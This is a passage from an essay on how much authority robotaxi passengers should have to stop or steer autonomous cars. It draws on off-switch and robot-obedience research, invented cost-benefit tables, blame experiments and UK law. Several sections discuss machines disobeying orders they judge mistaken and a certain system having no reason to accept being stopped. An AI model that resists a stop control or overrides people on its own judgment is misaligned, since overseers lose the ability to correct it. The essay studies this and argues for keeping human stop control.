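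In this model, a robotaxi that is certain the school bus's signals are off would have no reason to defer to a rider who sometimes makes mistakes, even though the car might be wrong and need stopping. A company should therefore not make the stop control depend on how certain the software is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a related point in a footnote, that even a robot with perfect knowledge of a person's wishes could choose disastrously if it lacked a key fact that the person had.

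The game also includes only one human, so it ignores the harm a rider's mistake could do to others, such as cyclists. It also assumes that people choose badly mostly when little is at stake, whereas a passenger may behave sensibly on an ordinary trip and panic when a lorry pulls out. The results are therefore more convincing for decisions that mainly affect the rider, such as whether to end the trip, than for decisions about which gap in traffic to enter.

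### What obedience costs

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) extended the question from off switches to orders in general. They think a self-driving car should defer to an owner who tries to take over because the car is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child turn on manual driving by accident.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" measures obedience as the probability that a robot follows an order, and compares the value the robot achieves with the value of following every order. If people always gave the best order, the ideal robot would always obey. If people sometimes make mistakes, a robot that works out what they want from their past orders can do better than one that takes each order literally, but only by disobeying some of them.

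This assumes the robot has a good model of what people care about. Suppose a car's model of its riders includes only travel time and price, and assumes they always want less of both. If a rider feels sick and asks to stop halfway, the model has no reason to favor stopping, because it wastes time and money. The car would treat every such request as a mistake, however many sick riders asked.

In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out some of the things people cared about obeyed less than they should have. Some did worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more often and still did better than the always-obedient robot. A designer who is unsure whether nausea matters to passengers should therefore include it in the car's model.

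The researchers also proposed a test for a faulty model. The robot obeys its first ten orders, whatever they are, and checks whether its model can explain them. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. That advice seems to suit robotaxis. The advantage of disobeying comes from learning about a person over many orders, and a passenger may give only one order in a 20-minute ride. A company can learn from its other riders, but it still has little evidence about why this one wants to get out. The simulated robot and human also wanted the same thing, and no one else was in the simulation, so the advice applies better to a request to stop than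 to an order to pull out in front of a bus.

### How much an objection is worth

Neither model shows how often a rider's objection would be right. An invented example can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose the car makes a dangerous error in one of every million moments of driving. Riders object to 80% of those errors, and also to one in every 100,000 sound decisions. Over 100 million moments, that gives:

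| | Moments | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| The car is wrong | 100 | 80 |
| The car is right | 99,999,900 | About 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,080 objections, about 7.4%, are right. Riders in this example are good judges, since they catch most errors and very rarely complain about good driving. Most of their objections are still wrong because the car rarely makes errors.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the car should ignore them. Most household smoke alarms go off because of burnt toast, and people keep them because a false alarm is cheap and a fire is not. The same comparison for the car is:

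allow the control if p × B > (1 − p) × c

Here p is the probability that an objection is right, B is the harm prevented by acting on a right objection, and c is the harm caused by acting on a wrong one. If B is 100 units, each objection prevents 7.4 units of harm on average.

If a needless stop does 0.1 units of harm, the average harm is about 0.09, so riders should be able to stop the car. If a needless steering input does 20 units, because it may make the car hit someone, the average harm is about 18.5, and riders should not be able to steer. The result changes when the harm from a needless intervention, c, reaches about 8. A stop on a quiet street does much less harm than that, but a sudden stop in the fast lane of a motorway at night might reach it, in which case riders should not be able to stop the car there.

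The example assumes that the rider acts in time and that the action works. If only one in ten of the correct objections came early enough, eight of the 1,080 objections would help, and the break-even cost would fall from 8 to about 0.75. The low-cost stop would still be worth allowing. The example overstates the benefit of steering, because it assumes that a rider who correctly notices an error also steers correctly.

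It also treats all errors as equally harmful, and all needless stops as equally harmful, and counts harm to people outside the car on the same scale as harm to those inside. Real objections would be less evenly spread. Riders would probably object more often in heavy rain, when the car may also be wrong more often, and if the button were within easy reach.

Even if pranksters added 10,000 malicious stops to the 1,000 mistaken ones, the needless stops would do 1,100 units of harm, while correct objections would still prevent 8,000. Better software would weaken the case for an override because there would be fewer errors to catch. But if passengers kept objecting to sound decisions at the same rate, the software would have to become 80 times more reliable before a low-harm stop was no longer worthwhile.

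### Orders that a car could refuse

A company could also decide which orders to obey according to the car's reason for refusing. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that a machine should always explain a refusal, and that the user should be able to overrule some refusals but not others:

| Why the machine refuses | Whether the user can overrule it |
|---|---|
| It cannot do the task | No |
| The order would endanger the user | Yes |
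| The order would endanger other people or the surroundings | No |
| The order would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| The order is illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| The order would be inefficient | In an emergency |

In one example, a passenger who urgently needs to get to a hospital orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. The car refuses, and the passenger forces it to turn. Under the proposed scheme, the passenger could do this only after understanding that the turn was illegal and accepting liability for it.

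The scheme has the right priorities, but it relies on the car to classify each order into the correct row. A U-turn is often illegal because it endangers other drivers, and in that case the passenger should not be able to insist. But as with shared control, a car that falsely detected a vehicle on an empty street would also refuse the order, and the passenger would have no way to correct it.

Liability is even harder to transfer in a hurry. A passenger who has chest pains cannot meaningfully agree to terms on a touchscreen. Some delay may be acceptable for a manoeuvre such as a U-turn, and a support worker could discuss it with the passenger. Passengers should be able to stop the car without first accepting liability, because that requirement would discourage people who have good reasons to get out.

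### Whether blame follows control

Experiments suggest that people don't assign blame solely according to who has control, so giving passengers more control may not simply give them more responsibility. Many people would still say that responsibility should follow control, so that someone answers for the driving if they take it over but not if they cannot affect it.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, gave American volunteers short stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. In some, a car drove while a person supervised it. In others, the car drove entirely by itself. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each party was to blame and how far each had caused the death. The averages from one study of 779 people combine the two ratings:

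| What happened | The person in the car | The car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| The car was on a safe course, and the supervising person swerved into the pedestrian | 83.1 | 22.1 |
| The car failed to avoid the pedestrian, and the supervising person did not intervene | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| A fully automated car failed to avoid the pedestrian | 32.6 | 75.6 |
| A fully automated car swerved into the pedestrian | 29.6 | 80.6 |

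The first row and the difference between a supervising person and someone in a fully automated car both fit the principle that responsibility follows control. But participants gave the occupant of a fully automated car about 30 points for a death that person could not have prevented. The researchers suggest that people may see passengers as accepting some responsibility just by getting in.

When a person was supervising, the car or its maker also received a lower rating for the same failure, 59.5 instead of 75.6. An override that passengers rarely used could therefore benefit a company even if it never prevented a crash, because the public might ask why nobody had used it.

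The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) published an expanded set of five studies, including one in which a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read realistic news articles. In that study, when both the person and the car made mistakes, participants still blamed the person more, but by less than 3 points, compared with about 17 in the first two online studies. All the crashes were hypothetical, and none involved a passenger whose only control was a stop button. Such a passenger might be blamed as much as a supervising driver, as little as an ordinary occupant, or somewhere in between.

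TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports a related experiment in which participants put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". This person takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. After the accident at Three Mile Island, early news reports focused on the operators' mistakes, although poor instruments and neglected maintenance had helped cause them.

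Her example from the roads is Uber's crash in Tempe, after which the local police chief quickly suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while Uber faced no criminal charges. The case only partly fits the idea, because the operator was paid to watch the road and did not. The idea would fit a passenger better, because someone who bought a ride home hasn't promised to watch the road and may not know that a stop button could have helped.

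Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and the law can assign responsibility more carefully. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls a person who is in a position to control a self-driving car but is not controlling it a "user-in-charge". The Act generally protects this person from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, and lets regulators hold the company behind the system to account. A user-in-charge who takes control of the car takes on a driver's responsibilities again.

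The Act also says that a vehicle is not travelling autonomously if a person is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A company could therefore offer passengers a stop button, but it would have trouble claiming that the car drove itself if it relied on them to watch the road and press the button. Pressing the button would probably not turn a passenger into a driver, because the car's equipment would still control the braking and steering.

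Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a similar view in its 2017 report, which said accountability was shifting from motorists to manufacturers, operators and public authorities. Awad and colleagues quote another of its rules, that those who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice people who are not involved. The commission was discussing how companies should program cars for unavoidable crashes. If the rule were applied to passengers, it would count against any control that let them protect themselves by driving at someone else, as Fulop might have been tempted to do.

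Responsibility can follow control reasonably well if the law distinguishes between kinds of control. A passenger who steers into a cyclist has chosen where the car goes and should answer for it. A passenger who presses a stop button in good faith has only reported a problem, and the company decides how the car brakes. A passenger who presses nothing should not be at fault, because otherwise every passenger would have to monitor the car. Ordinary rules on reckless behaviour could probably deal with someone who stops a car on a motorway as a joke.

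### What people say they want

Most people surveyed want some way to take control. In a 2016 University of Michigan survey by Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak, more than nine in ten American drivers said they would want a steering wheel and pedals, or some other controls, even in a completely self-driving car.

That is a large majority, but it doesn't show that passengers would use the controls well or still want them after a hundred uneventful rides. The respondents were drivers imagining a car that hardly any of them had tried. Many people will evidently accept less control than the survey suggests, since Waymo's riders now take hundreds of thousands of trips a week in cars they are not allowed to drive. But they may accept this only because no robotaxi company offers a passenger brake.

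A survey of current riders would be more useful if it asked about particular controls. A rider who asks for "control" may mean a brake pedal, or may only want to be sure the car will let them out. Fulop, for example, wanted Waymo to change its policy on driving away from attackers. A steering wheel would have addressed his complaint, but so might a support worker with permission to reverse the car.

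### Four levels of authority

We can use the earlier numbers to compare four designs over 100 million moments of driving. We assume an immediate stop works for all 80 correct objections. A stop request is slower because the car looks for a suitable place, so we assume it works for only 20 of them. We also assume each requested stop that doesn't help causes a loss of 0.01 units, because the car is at the kerb.

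| Passenger's authority | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Net benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0 | 0 | 0 | The passenger cannot correct an error or choose to leave |
| Stop request | 2,000 | About 11 | About 1,990 | The car may make the error before it stops |
| Immediate stop | 8,000 | 100 | 7,900 | The car may stop somewhere dangerous |
| Full control | 8,000 | 20,000 | −12,000 | A mistaken passenger can hit somebody |

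The numbers are invented, so the order of the results matters more than their values. Either kind of stop is better than no override, and no override is better than giving every passenger full control. A company that worries about untrained passengers driving therefore has a good argument against giving them pedals, but not against giving them a stop button.

Which of the two kinds of stop is better depends on the road. On a city street at 30 km/h, an immediate stop does little harm and may save a pedestrian. On a motorway, it could cause more than 8 units of harm, in which case it would do more harm than good on average, and stopping on the hard shoulder would be better. Because the car can identify the road it is on, it could respond differently to the same button. It would need to tell the passenger what it was doing, and the exceptions to the immediate stop would need to be few and fixed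 in advance. Otherwise, an ADS that misread the road could keep driving when it should stop immediately.

Full control makes more sense once the car has stopped. A person can first look around, talk to a support worker and check that nobody is near the wheels, so a needless input does much less harm than at speed. The police officer who drove a Waymo out of an ambulance's way in Austin did all of this while the car was stopped. A sober, licensed passenger could sometimes move a car out of the way too, at walking pace, if it had a steering wheel and the company agreed to unlock it.
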